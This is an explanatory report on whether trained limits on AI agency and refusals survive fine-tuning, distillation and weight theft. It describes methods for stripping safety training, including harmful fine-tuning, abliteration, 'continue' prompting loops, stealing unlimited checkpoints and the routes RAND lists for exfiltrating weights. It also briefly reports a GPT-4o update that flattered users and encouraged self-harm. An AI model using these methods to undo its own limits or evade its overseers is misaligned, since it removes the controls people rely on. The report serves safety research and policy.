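# Do limits on AI agency built in by training survive fine-tuning and weight theft?

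## What is a limit on agency that training puts in?

A training-based limit on agency is a restriction on how far an AI model acts on its own that is built into the model itself rather than the software around it. A developer might train a model to stop and ask before each risky action, or might try to keep it from becoming good at long independent projects. Such limits are harder to maintain when someone else obtains a copy of the model, because that person can train it further, which may remove the limit. How much work this takes probably depends on the type of limit.

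### How a model gets its weights

A language model consists of a very large set of numbers, called weights, and a fairly short program that uses them to turn input text into output text. The program is similar across models, and most of what sets a model apart is in its weights, so anyone who has the weights can run and alter the model. In this report, a holder is anyone other than the developer who has a copy of the weights, whether through download, leak or theft.

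The weights start out random. In pretraining, the model repeatedly predicts the next fragment of text in an enormous body of writing and code. After each batch, the training program shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have improved the predictions. Each shift is called a step. Pretraining teaches the model language, facts and programming, but the resulting model only continues text and is not yet an assistant.

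Fine-tuning trains an existing model further on a comparatively small amount of data. Developers do it before release. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 describes pretraining followed by "rigorous post-training and fine-tuning" to turn the model into an assistant with particular values. Anyone who has the model's weights can fine-tune it afterwards with the same methods. In supervised fine-tuning, the trainer supplies inputs paired with the outputs the model should give. In reinforcement learning, the model attempts a task without an example answer to copy, a program or another model scores the attempt, and training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely.

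Low-rank adapters reduce how many numbers either method has to train. The trainer freezes the original weights and learns a small correction to them. For a grid of weights W with d rows and d columns, the correction is the product BA of two thin grids. B has d rows and r columns, and A has r rows and d columns. The adapted model uses W + BA, so the trainer learns 2dr numbers instead of d². With d at 4,096 and r at 8, that is about 65,500 numbers, or 0.4 percent of the original 16.8 million.

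To act, a model also needs a scaffold, the program around it that gives it tools and memory and calls it repeatedly. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a Gradient Institute report for the Australian government, describes the resulting loop, in which the model plans, acts through its tools, observes the outcome, and repeats. (The report calls the part that runs the loop a harness and uses "scaffold" only for the tools and memory; here "scaffold" covers both.) More importantly, the report says that a scaffold is necessary but not sufficient. Today's agents owe much of their competence to reinforcement learning inside the companies that train the models, on tasks that require multi-step plans and tool use. Some of the skill therefore has to be in the weights, which gives a developer something to limit. If a scaffold alone could turn any model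 into a capable agent, a limit in the weights could do little to restrict agency.

### Agency and intelligence

Being good at a task and pursuing it without supervision are different properties, although tests tend to mix them. Boddy and Joseph (2025), in *Regulating the Agency of LLM-based Agents*, make this complaint about agent benchmarks, which mostly count completed tasks. They propose to treat agency as a property separate from intelligence, with three dimensions:

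- **Preference rigidity** is how consistently a system keeps its preferences and ways of deciding across tasks, whatever the task at hand needs.
- **Independent operation** is how far it proceeds on reasonable assumptions without repeatedly going back to a person for clarification.
- **Goal persistence** is how far it keeps after a goal despite obstacles, changing its approach when the first one fails.

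A developer might intend a coding model only for short, supervised tasks, such as fixing a function or writing a test, after which it hands the work back to a programmer. The developer wants this model to have low independence and low persistence. But a model that hands the work back every time, however the user words the request, has a very rigid preference for doing so. A durable limit on independence and persistence may therefore require high rigidity, which a single "agency level" would hide.

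Boddy and Joseph hypothesise that simple statistical probes could measure each dimension from a model's internal activity, and that software could then raise or lower that activity while the model runs. They propose this as a basis for legal upper limits on agency, and as a middle way between unrestricted agents and "Scientist AI", a proposal for models with no agency. They have not tested the scheme, and they say that it still needs empirical validation and that their dimensions may not be sufficient.

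Agency and intelligence may not separate as cleanly as the proposal needs, because trying another strategy after one fails requires the ability to think of another. Boddy and Joseph themselves cite Vending-Bench, a benchmark on which agents fail to keep up coherent behaviour over long periods, and that looks more like a lack of skill than a tendency to give up. Independent operation is closer to a pure habit, since the same model can ask or not ask. It seems safer to think of agency as part tendency and part ability. A developer can limit either, and the two kinds of limit might be undone in very different ways.

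### Refusing, losing the skill, never having it

Suppose the developer of the coding model already has a version that can work overnight on a large project. The easiest way to limit its agency is to train a *disposition*, by fine-tuning it on examples in which the model makes an edit or two and then asks for approval, or declines the overnight job. The resulting model doesn't do the long job, although it still could.

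You can tell very little about what a model is able to do from what it is disposed to do, so developers test the two separately. Anthropic keeps a "helpful-only" version of its models, without safeguards. When it tested whether Opus 5 could run a political influence campaign by itself, the finished model refused, which didn't show whether it was able to. Anthropic reports that the helpful-only version fell well short of what an autonomous operation would need.

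Some dispositions may be overcome without any further training. ExploitBench, a test in the same system card, requires a model to turn known flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine into working attacks within 300 turns. In one version, whenever the model stopped early without full success, the scaffold inserted a prompt to keep trying. With these prompts, Opus 5's average rose from 9.62 to 10.14 of the 16 capabilities that the test counts. The gain was small, but nobody had trained the model to stop early. If a coding model's only limit were that it stops after a few edits, a loop that sends "continue" would take almost no effort and would be the first thing a holder tried.

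The developer could instead aim for a *removed skill* through unlearning, which is further training meant to make the model lose track of a task after a dozen actions while it still fixes single functions well. Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025), in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*, a statement of Google DeepMind's strategy, call it ideal to remove a dangerous capability entirely. They add that this has "remained elusive technically" and may damage beneficial uses too much to be practical. Such damage should be a bigger problem for agency than for, say, knowledge of a particular pathogen, because a long coding job is made of short ones. The model reads an error message, forms a guess, edits, runs the tests and reads the next error message, and a supervised assistant needs all of those abilities too. That leaves something like the ability to keep track of a plan, and it is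 hard to see how to remove that without harming the other abilities.

Alternatively, the developer could intervene earlier in training, so that the limit is a *skill never taught*. It would leave long unsupervised projects out of the reinforcement learning, and perhaps filter records of such work out of the pretraining data. If Reid and colleagues are right about where agentic competence comes from, this should limit what the model can do. Anyone holding the weights would then have to teach the model the skill, because there would be no hidden ability to uncover.

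These versions of the coding model might all look the same to an ordinary user, who sees a tool that does a little work and hands it back. The difference appears when someone who has the weights starts fine-tuning the model.

### A developer that tried it: Anthropic and hacking

In 2026 Anthropic reported two attempts to limit a capability during training. Both concerned cyberattack skills, not agency, but they are about the closest public examples from a leading developer.

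The first was Claude Opus 4.7, released in April. Anthropic wrote that during its training "we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities", meaning to reduce cyber capabilities while letting other skills grow. The announcement gives neither the method nor the size of the effect. In *Opus 4.7 Part 1*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz summed up the cyber test results as similar to those of the previous model, Opus 4.6. Opus 4.7 was clearly better at programming in general, so the flat cyber scores could mean that the suppression partly worked, or that the new programming skill did not carry over to cyber tasks. Telling these apart would require a twin model trained without the experiment, and Anthropic has published no such comparison.

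Anthropic released Opus 5 in July. According to its *Introducing Claude Opus 5*, the company intentionally avoided training the model on cyber tasks, as it had with the preceding Opus 4.8, and the model "nevertheless improved substantially" at them because it had become more capable in general. The system card gives figures for these tasks, all with outside safeguards switched off. Anthropic also has a stronger model, Mythos 5, which it gives only to selected organisations.

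| Test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench: complete attacks on the Chrome engine | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| OSS-Fuzz: share of open-source targets with any flaw found | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete attacks | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| Firefox 147: working attacks in 250 trials | 22 | 131 | 221 |
| CyScenarioBench: multi-stage operations solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

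Anthropic withheld deliberate cyber training from both Opus models, but the number of complete attacks on ExploitBench still rose from 2 to 99 between them, so withholding the training did not keep the skill out. It may have limited the skill, since Opus 5 finds flaws about as well as Mythos 5 but is much worse at building attacks from them. However, Mythos 5 is also more capable overall, so the withheld training may not explain the whole gap.

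Testers disagree about whether there is much of a gap. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body, ran an early version of Opus 5 through three simulated networks, where an attack takes a long chain of actions. It judged Opus 5 and Mythos 5 "similarly capable" of attacking small, weakly defended networks from the inside. Opus 5 took over one of the networks completely in eight of ten attempts. The missing training had little visible effect on these tests, which are the ones most like agency. But Opus 5 scored well behind Mythos 5 on CyScenarioBench, which also strings together many stages.

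This carries over only partly to the coding model. Anthropic left out a subject, while it pushed general agentic skill as hard as it could. It advertised Opus 4.7 as a model to which users could hand coding work that "previously needed close supervision". A developer who wanted to leave out agency would have to withhold the general skill itself, and nobody in these documents did. The lesson that related abilities fill gaps still applies, and more abilities are related to carrying out long tasks than to hacking.

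### Limits that stay behind

Most of the limits on commercial models are at least partly outside the weights. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 is an example. Anthropic sells Fable 5 to the public and gives selected partners Mythos 5, which is the same underlying model with some safeguards lifted. For hacking, the difference is a set of classifiers, which the company describes as "separate AI systems", that detect dangerous requests and pass them to a weaker model. In Anthropic's tests, the classifiers kept Fable 5 from making any progress on offensive cyber tasks. Without them, the company says, the model has the strongest cyber capabilities in the world. A thief who copied Fable 5's weights but not the classifiers would have a model with the same hacking capabilities as Mythos 5.

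The same holds for less obvious cases. The first filter on Opus 5 is a probe that reads the model's internal activity, but it is an added component, and a holder can run the weights without it. Boddy and Joseph's sliders would have this weakness too, since they adjust the activity from outside while the model runs. For the coding model, the outside limits would be a cap on the number of actions, an approval button, or a scaffold with no access to the command line. Each works well while the developer runs the service, but a holder can write a new scaffold without these limits.

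Shah and colleagues make a similar distinction. They list trained refusals and capability suppression, along with monitoring and access restrictions, as defences against misuse through the developer's intended interfaces, and put theft of the weights in a separate category, security.

### How to say how long a limit lasts

Researchers who test whether a limit survives further training need a measure of the attacker's effort. The most common is the number of training steps, but some use the number of examples in the attacker's data, the amount of computing, or the money spent. These measures can rank the same two attacks in opposite orders. For example, an attack that runs 1,000 steps on one example at a time takes ten times as many steps as one that runs 100 steps on batches of 64, but it processes only 1,000 examples, compared with 6,400.

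The amount of computing an attack needs also depends on the model. By a common rule of thumb, training a model with N weights on D fragments of text takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, so an identical attack on a model ten times the size needs ten times as much computing. The cost in money also depends on factors the formula omits. Low-rank adapters need far less memory than full fine-tuning, so they run on cheaper machines even when the number of steps is the same. Data may be free if someone has already published it, or expensive if experts must write it.

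These units are even less reliable for agency. A training example for undoing refusals is one question and one answer, while an example of a long coding project may include hundreds of actions. In reinforcement learning, much of the compute goes to having the model attempt tasks repeatedly before each update. A count of steps leaves that out, so it would make teaching a model to work alone seem to take little more compute than teaching it to stop refusing.

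Fine-tuning that removes a limit may also make the model worse at everything else. An attacker gains little from a coding model that will work all night but can no longer program. A limit that breaks after few steps, but only by ruining the model, may therefore protect better than one that takes longer to break and leaves the model intact. Detecting this difference requires testing the model's general ability before and after fine-tuning, as well as reporting the attacker's effort.

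Finally, judging when a limit has failed depends on elicitation, the effort put into bringing out the most a model can do. When it released Opus 4.7, Anthropic noted that it had revised Opus 4.6's score on one cyber benchmark from 66.6 to 73.8, with the same weights, after changing the settings of its test scaffold to draw out more of the skill. A weak test could record a skill as still missing when whoever holds the weights has already recovered it. Even a good measurement of how hard a dangerous capability is to reach doesn't measure the danger itself. Shah and colleagues write that testers can now quantify this difficulty, but that relating it to overall risk needs more research.

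## How do others come to hold the weights, and what can they then do?

A developer may publish a model's weights, or someone with a licensed copy may pass them on. An employee may steal them, or an outsider may break in and copy them. The route affects what else the holder gets, such as older versions of the model that never had the limits on agency.

### Release and leaks

Most holders download the weights with the developer's permission. OpenAI's open-weight model gpt-oss-120b had over 3 million downloads a month from a single website, according to Casper, O'Brien and colleagues (2026), in *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management*. They also see benefits in releasing weights. For example, the release of the Chinese model DeepSeek R1 let independent researchers do safety work on a model close to the frontier.

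Leaks usually start with a limited release. Meta gave its LLaMA model to researchers who applied for it, and in March 2023 the model appeared online for anyone to download. In January 2024 the head of the French company Mistral confirmed that an employee of an early customer had leaked one of its models. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by the American research organisation RAND, describes these incidents as "at least one known case (and arguably two)" of an irreversible leak of a leading model. Neither required breaking into the developer's systems. Any customer who runs a model on its own machines could leak it in the same way, and the developer would then gain nothing by guarding its own copy.

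### What it takes to stop a thief

RAND researchers interviewed 32 experts, including security staff at AI companies and national security officials, and listed 38 ways to steal weights that a developer means to keep private. Many are ordinary, such as guessing a password, bribing an employee, getting an accomplice hired, or finding an extra copy in a less secure place. Each can work by itself, so excellent protection against hackers does little to stop a bribed engineer. The experts generally agreed that insiders are a significant source of risk.

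RAND then defined five security levels (SL) by the attackers that each should usually stop.

| Level | Attackers it should usually stop | Examples of measures |
| --- | --- | --- |
| SL1 | Amateurs, and untargeted mass attacks | Multifactor login, access logs |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | Weights kept only on servers, every copy monitored |
| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard; two independent layers of security |
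| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | Isolated storage, hardware limits on outgoing data; four layers |
| SL5 | The few top-priority operations of the most capable states | A completely isolated network; eight layers |

The limit on outgoing data works because a frontier model's weights take up terabytes, while an answer to a user takes up a few kilobytes. If the hardware lets out one megabyte per second, copying two terabytes takes about 23 days, which gives the defender time to notice. RAND's experts argued heatedly over whether such limits are effective and whether they would interfere with legitimate use.

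They disagreed even more about what the top levels require. Some thought the SL3 measures would stop everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a major state. RAND itself concluded that "achieving SL5 is currently not possible". Since then, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (2026) has set out a first version of requirements for data centres at that level, but its publication doesn't show that any data centre meets them.

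### How secure the developers are

Leading developers don't publish a rating on RAND's scale, so the available ratings are outsiders' guesses. *Closing the AI Security Gap*, an essay from 2026, puts these developers at roughly SL3, which is enough to disrupt criminals and insiders but not states. *Security*, a talk on the research organisation FAR.AI's website, mentions that weights are sometimes still stored on researchers' own hardware and laptops, which would not meet even SL2.

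Anthropic has published more about its aims than its results. It uses its own scale, and its "ASL-3" is not the same as RAND's SL3. In May 2025 Anthropic narrowed its ASL-3 security standard so that it no longer covers sophisticated insiders or state-compromised insiders. RAND's SL3 is supposed to stop insiders, so a company could meet Anthropic's standard and still fall short of SL3.

Anthropic had also set a more ambitious goal for its next level, ASL-4: to protect weights from theft by states. *AI companies have started saying safeguards are load-bearing*, an essay from that period, called Anthropic the only company with such a goal and expressed doubt that it was on track. In 2026 Anthropic replaced the policy. Its announcement, *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, cited RAND's verdict and conceded that Anthropic might be unable to meet the higher requirements alone. Anthropic describes the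 goals in its new safety roadmaps, including those for security, as "not hard commitments but rather public goals". Anyone designing a limit on agency should therefore probably assume that a determined state could get the weights.

### Has anyone stolen frontier weights?

As of early December 2026, no confirmed theft of a closed frontier model's weights appears to be publicly known. There were several security incidents in 2026, but none of the companies involved reported losing weights.

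In April, according to *Closing the AI Security Gap*, a group of unauthorised users reportedly gained access to Anthropic's Mythos Preview, a model available only to selected organisations. They used access that Anthropic had given to a contractor. Being able to use the model is much less than having its weights, because Anthropic could still cut them off from the machines running it.

In October the FBI arrested an OpenAI engineer on a charge of secretly recording conversations. The company had found a recording device plugged into the back of a conference-room television, according to ABC News' *Employee arrested after listening device found in OpenAI conference room* (2026). OpenAI said it had "no indications" that the engineer had improperly accessed or taken model weights. The Chinese news site Ifeng reported in November that the engineer had pleaded not guilty. A microphone can't capture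 terabytes of weights, but RAND's *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (2026) warns that a brief conversation can be enough to give away some of the methods behind a model.

Later that month the security startup Cathedral announced that its AI agents had got into Anthropic's business systems in under 12 hours. *AI Agents Reached Anthropic Systems in Under 12 Hours* (Chowdhary, 2026) reports that the agents entered through other companies' sales, HR and IT software and reached salary details and internal messages, including some about Anthropic's advanced models. Anthropic confirmed limited access but said the agents never reached weights or source code. The two companies still dispute how serious the intrusion was.

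All of these assurances come from the companies themselves, and the lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened. RAND reports that most advanced intruders go undiscovered inside a system for years. Many of its national security experts said that the vast majority of the top-level state attacks they knew of had never become public. A thief who posts the weights online reveals the theft, but one who wants to use the model privately has good reason to keep quiet.

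### Copying a model through its answers

A rival can also copy much of what a model does without getting its weights. In distillation, the rival sends the model a great many questions and trains its own model on the answers. In a joint advisory of September 2026, three US agencies (the NSA, CISA and FBI) accuse six Chinese companies, including DeepSeek and Alibaba, of doing this on a huge scale since at least late 2024, taking billions of tokens (fragments of text) from versions of Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok. Rivals are apparently already after the abilities that a limit on agency would hold back, since the agencies include "agentic functions" in what they say DeepSeek copied and accuse StepFun of using American models to improve its own model's agentic functions.

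The copy has different weights from the original, and it can learn from the original only what shows up in the answers. The developer also keeps some control, because it can still change the model that gives those answers or cut off access to it. The agencies advise developers to look for suspicious accounts and subtly alter the answers those accounts get, which would make the copy worse. Neither measure works against someone who already has the weights.

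Limits outside the weights should therefore protect better against distillation than against theft. The agencies report that Moonshot AI extracted significant data from Claude Fable 5 to train its Kimi-K3 model. As long as Fable 5's classifiers work, they also keep hacking skills out of the answers a distiller can collect.

The agencies don't discuss whether a limit on agency in the weights would carry over to the copy. Suppose the developer of the coding model from earlier has trained it to make two edits and then ask for approval. A model trained on its unedited answers would probably pick up the habit, because those answers include the requests for approval. But the distiller could answer "continue" every time, delete the requests, and join the pieces into one long example of uninterrupted work. A copy trained on such examples could learn to code without learning to stop for approval.

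If the developer had removed the skill or never taught it, the answers would contain no good examples of long projects, and the copy would more likely lack the skill too. But the limit would do little to restrict the copy if the distiller could get those examples from another company's model. The agencies say that MiniMax drew on both Claude and Gemini models, and StepFun on both Claude and GPT.

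Distillation may also get cheaper. Townsend (2026) reports in *Stolen AI Reasoning Could Help China Build Cheaper Rivals* that researchers at Xint found a flaw at OpenAI that let them move reasoning traces from one model to another. These traces are the working a model writes out before it answers. An agent's traces probably contain much of its planning, so they should be especially useful to someone copying agency.

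### What a thief may get that a downloader does not

Someone who downloads an open-weight model usually gets only the finished version that the developer chose to publish. The developer knew that strangers could fine-tune it and had a chance to prepare, for example by filtering the training data. A thief gets a model that the developer expected to keep behind its own filters and monitors. The stolen model is probably also stronger, since Casper and colleagues cite estimates that open-weight models trail the frontier by 6 to 12 months.

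Running a stolen model is fairly easy. According to RAND, it requires only computing power and the model's architecture, the design that determines how the program uses the weights. RAND estimated that the computing power cost less than half a cent per thousand tokens for the models of the time. The architecture is much less information than the weights, so it is easier to steal, and a thief might also infer it from the weights. For agentic work, the thief could write a scaffold or steal the developer's.

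A thief might not have to undo the limit, because some copies of the weights never had it. Developers save copies called checkpoints at intermediate stages of training. Suppose the developer of the coding model first taught it to work overnight and then trained it to stop and ask. A checkpoint saved between those two stages can do the overnight work but has no limit. Anthropic also keeps helpful-only versions of its models, without safeguards, for testing. If a thief takes a file like these, it doesn't matter how well the limit would have withstood fine-tuning.

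This argument is based on how developers work, and no public case is known, but RAND's two reports support parts of it. The 2024 report lists training and research, separately from the systems that serve customers, as places where models need protection, so there is more than one place to steal from. The 2026 report adds that a developer's know-how is spread over source code, documentation and experimental systems. A thief who reaches those systems might also find scaffolds, or the training data for agentic skills, which would make it easier to rebuild a skill that the stolen model lacks.

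How much the argument matters depends on how someone gets the weights. A customer who leaks a licensed copy has only the finished version. An intruder on the machines that answer users' questions probably finds only that version too, because developers have no reason to keep old checkpoints there. An insider in the research department might be able to reach the old checkpoints as well. Developers could reduce the risk by deleting old checkpoints or guarding them more strictly than the finished model, but they need to keep a helpful-only version for as long as they want to test with it.

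How much an early checkpoint helps a thief also depends on the type of limit. The thief can use one to get around a trained habit or a removed skill equally well, because in both cases the checkpoint has the skill and lacks the limit. If the developer never taught the skill, no checkpoint of that model has it. I think this is the best argument for leaving a skill out from the start if theft is the main worry. But the developer may have another model with the skill, as Anthropic has Mythos 5 alongside Opus 5, and a thief with a choice would take that one.

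### Unlimited attempts and no recall

A downloader and a thief can do much the same things with a copy of the weights. The developer's safeguards outside the model no longer apply, and, as Casper and colleagues point out, nobody can centrally monitor what holders do. When someone attacks a closed model through the developer's service, the developer may notice, close the account and fix the weakness. Someone who holds the weights can attack the model in private as often as their computing budget allows.

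Even unreliable methods are useful to someone who holds the weights, because they can try repeatedly. If each attempt to remove a limit has an independent 1 percent chance of working, the chance that at least one of 300 attempts works is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95 percent. The holder could do better by learning from the failures. They can also keep an untouched copy of the weights, so an attempt that ruins the model loses them only the computing time.

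A developer that has released a model's weights can stop distributing them, which makes the model harder to get, but it has no reliable way to stop people from using and sharing the copies they have. Casper and colleagues illustrate this with two OpenAI models. After an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, outside testers found that the model flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm, and OpenAI went back to the previous version. It could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model. Casper and colleagues therefore recommend releasing models in stages, starting with partial access, so that the developer can find problems while it can still change its plans.

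A developer who releases a model with limited agency therefore has to get the limit right the first time. If someone finds a cheap way around it a month later, that method works on every existing copy. People who hold the weights can also wait for better fine-tuning methods and cheaper computing, while the limit in their copy stays the same.

Time helps the developer in one way, by making old models less attractive to attack. If open-weight models without the limit catch up with a stolen model in 6 to 12 months, the holder has little reason to keep working on the stolen one after that. If the limit withstood fine-tuning until then, it would have delayed the holder by up to a year.

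## How much fine-tuning does it take to undo a trained refusal?

For trained refusals, the delay has usually been much shorter than a year. Since 2023, researchers have removed them with as few as ten training examples, or within an hour of computing. Refusals are dispositions, like the coding model's habit of stopping to ask for approval, and are the best-studied stand-in for that kind of limit, though an imperfect one.

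### The first experiments

In *Fine-tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's open-weight Llama-2-7b-Chat and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo, which customers could fine-tune through a paid service without getting the weights. The training data paired harmful requests with answers that complied. The researchers then gave each model 330 different harmful requests, and GPT-4 graded the answers from 1 to 5 for harmfulness.

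Fine-tuning on ten examples raised the share of GPT-3.5 Turbo's answers that got the most harmful grade from 1.8 percent to 88.8 percent. For Llama-2, the share rose from 0.3 percent to 50.0 percent with ten examples and 80.3 percent with fifty. The ten-example run took five training steps on Llama-2 and cost less than $0.20 on OpenAI's service. The models also complied with requests unlike those in the training data. Ten examples can't teach a model much about crime in general, so the models must already have had most of what they needed to answer.

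In *Shadow Alignment*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2023) got similar results on eight models from five organisations, using 100 examples and one hour of graphics processor time. The altered models stayed useful for ordinary questions. The training data contained only single questions in English, but the models also complied in longer conversations and in French and Chinese.

In their 2023 study, Qi and colleagues also found that fine-tuning can weaken refusals by accident. They fine-tuned both models on Alpaca, a popular collection of harmless instructions and answers. The share of most-harmful answers rose from 5.5 to 31.8 percent for GPT-3.5 Turbo, and from 0.3 to 16.1 percent for Llama-2. A careful company can reduce this damage by mixing examples of refusals into its data. Even with 100 harmful examples in the data, adding 100 examples of refusals lowered GPT-3.5 Turbo's rate from 91.8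 to 23.0 percent. But a holder who wants the refusals gone will leave those examples out.

### TamperBench

These early experiments used models that are now old, and each research group chose its own attacks and measure of harm. *TamperBench* (Hossain, Kowal and colleagues, 2026) put 21 open-weight models through the same nine kinds of tampering. Six were fine-tuning on harmful examples in different forms, and two were fine-tuning on harmless data. The ninth left the weights unchanged and altered the model's internal activity while it ran. For each model and kind of tampering, an automatic search tried 40 settings and kept the most harmful result, making up to 360 attempts on each model.

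The harmfulness score comes from StrongREJECT, a test in which another model grades each answer to a harmful request. The grader records whether the model refused (r is 1 if it did and 0 if not). It also rates how specific and how convincing the answer is (s and c, each from 1 to 5). The score is

(1 − r) × (s + c − 2) / 8

so a refusal scores 0 and a detailed, persuasive answer scores 1. After tampering, every one of the 21 models had a worst-case average above 0.74. A model could reach 0.74 by refusing about a fifth of the requests and answering the rest very well, or by answering all of them less well.

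Hossain and colleagues counted a result only if the model kept at least 90 percent of its original score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Without this minimum, the search tends to find broken models. The most harmful version of Qwen3-8B, a model from the Chinese company Alibaba, fell from 59 to 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, where guessing scores about 10 percent. It complied with harmful requests, but its answers would probably have been of little use.

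An attacker doesn't need to find the best method, because malicious methods do nearly as much damage on average. Among ordinary models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the worst-case scores were 0.86 to 0.90, while the average over all the malicious methods was 0.82 to 0.85. One special form of harmful fine-tuning did the most damage in 14 of the 21 models, but plain harmful fine-tuning came within 0.03 of it on average. Fine-tuning on harmless data did less damage. Llama-3-8B-Instruct averaged 0.35 after it, compared with 0.85 after the malicious methods.

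Five of the 21 models were variants of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that other researchers had trained to resist tampering. Most resisted it about as poorly as the original. The best, TAR, had a worst-case score 0.12 lower than the original's, but even before any attack it scored only about 18 percent on MMLU-Pro, compared with 45 percent for the original. Hossain and colleagues then applied seven defences themselves to three models, and none of the defences withstood the full attacks.

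Some defences did help against a much weaker attack, with at most 64 steps and only 2 percent harmful data. After tuning, one of them cut Qwen3-8B's score under this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. That might be useful to a company that sells fine-tuning as a service and can restrict what customers do, but someone who holds the weights has no such restrictions.

Small models looked a little more resistant, mostly because they wrote worse answers. After tampering, Qwen3-0.6B-Base refused about as often as the 8-billion-weight version but scored lower because its text was vaguer and less convincing. Larger models showed no sign of being better protected. In a smaller set of trials, harmful fine-tuning with adapters gave Llama-3-70B-Instruct a score of 0.93, compared with 0.83 for the 8-billion-weight version. TamperBench doesn't cover the leading open-weight models of late 2026, which are larger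 still.

The cap on lost ability is a weaker check on agency than on the other skills tested. When a model lost 10 percent or more on MMLU-Pro, it usually lost as much on tests of instruction-following, conversation, mathematics and coding, so MMLU-Pro is a fair proxy for those skills. But none of the tests involves a long project with hundreds of actions, where small errors can add up. An attack could stay within the cap and still leave the coding model too unreliable to work overnight.

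### Why refusals are fragile

The leading explanation is that safety training mostly changes how an answer begins, which Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) call shallow alignment in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*. Llama-2-7B-Chat opened its answers to harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize" 96.1 percent of the time. The pretrained version, which had no safety training, gave harmful answers to 68.6 percent of the requests. When the researchers started its answers with "I apologize, but I cannot", that figure dropped to 2.1 percent. The model had already learned in pretraining that text beginning with an apology rarely goes on to give the instructions, so safety training only had to teach it to begin with the apology.

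To see whether safety training really had taken this shortcut, they compared the two versions word by word (strictly, token by token) along a harmful answer. At each position, let p(w) be the probability that the safety-trained model gives to the next word w, and q(w) the probability from the pretrained model. The Kullback–Leibler divergence,

D = Σ p(w) log [p(w) / q(w)],

is zero if the two agree and grows as they differ. For both model families they tested, D was large at the first few words and much smaller later on. Once a harmful answer was under way, the safety-trained model continued it in much the same way as the untrained one would. When the researchers supplied more and more of the opening of a harmful answer, the share of requests that the safety-trained models completed rose from near zero to over 50 percent.

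This helps to explain why so few steps are enough. Supervised fine-tuning adjusts the weights to reduce the loss, which for an answer of words y₁, y₂, … to a request x is

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁ … yₜ₋₁).

Fine-tuning a model to comply changes the opening of its answer first, and the rest needs little change. Suppose the model gives a compliant first word a probability of 1 in 1,000, but gives each later word a probability of 1 in 2 once the answer has started that way. The first word then adds 6.9 to the loss and each later word only 0.7. Training has the largest effect where the loss is steepest, which here is at the first word. Qi and colleagues measured this pattern while fine-tuning Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples. The share of harmful answers rose from 1.5 percent to 22.4 percent after two steps, 76.4 percent after four and 87.9 percent after six.

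They attribute the shallowness to how developers train models. People who write example answers don't begin with bomb-making instructions and then switch to a refusal, so the model sees no examples of stopping partway. In reinforcement learning, a model that reliably opens with a refusal almost never produces a harmful beginning, so it has little chance to learn to recover from one.

If so, different training should produce deeper refusals, and there is some evidence that it can. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) compared a standard method with one that presents the training material in stages. It measured how much less likely each method made each word of an unsafe answer. The staged method's total effect was about three times as large, and its average effect between the 20th and 100th words was 9.0, compared with 3.3 for the standard method. Models trained in stages also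 responded more safely when someone else had written the start of the answer.

A model that resists a supplied opening may still be vulnerable to fine-tuning, because an attacker's examples contain whole answers and so also train against whatever the developer has added later in the answer. A deeper refusal might take more steps to remove, but the attacker still chooses the training data. The 2024 paper by Qi and colleagues includes a fine-tuning method that preserves refusals by limiting how much the first words of an answer can change, but it works only if the person doing the fine-tuning uses it.

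Abliteration, a method described in *Consiglieres in the Shadow* (Lin, Li and colleagues, 2025), removes refusals without any fine-tuning. It relies on the finding that refusals depend on one direction in the model's internal activity, and it edits the weights so that the model can no longer represent that direction. Because abliteration takes no training steps, the number of steps needed to fine-tune a refusal away is a poor measure of how well the refusal is protected. Like the results on opening words, the method suggests that a refusal is a small, separable addition to a model that could already answer.

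### Training a model to be an agent

Someone who has a model's weights and wants an agent may fine-tune the model on agent tasks without trying to remove its refusals. In *Unintended Misalignment from Agentic Fine-Tuning*, Hahm, Min and colleagues (2025) trained models on harmless demonstrations of using websites or writing and running code. They tested the models before and after training on both ordinary tasks and harmful ones, such as spreading misinformation or deleting system files. The table shows the results.

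| Model and training | Ordinary tasks completed | Harmful tasks completed | Harmful tasks refused |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama-3.1-8B, web | 2.4% → 22.4% | 23.8% → 61.9% | 31.8% → 7.9% |
| GLM-4-9B, web | 5.5% → 17.0% | 27.0% → 54.0% | 3.2% → 4.8% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, web | 3.0% → 7.3% | 14.3% → 57.1% | 3.2% → 12.7% |
| GPT-4o-mini, code | 41.1% → 70.2% | 30.1% → 42.0% | 40.1% → 37.0% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash, code | 50.8% → 83.9% | 50.2% → 77.8% | 19.9% → 3.2% |

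Every model completed more harmful tasks after training, but fewer refusals explain only part of the increase. Qwen2.5-7B refused four times as often as before, yet completed four times as many harmful web tasks. Before training, it rarely refused but usually failed at the tasks it tried, and agent training gave it the skill to complete them. Llama-3.1-8B and Gemini 2.0 Flash, by contrast, mostly stopped refusing. The three open-weight models also refused fewer harmful coding tasks after code training.

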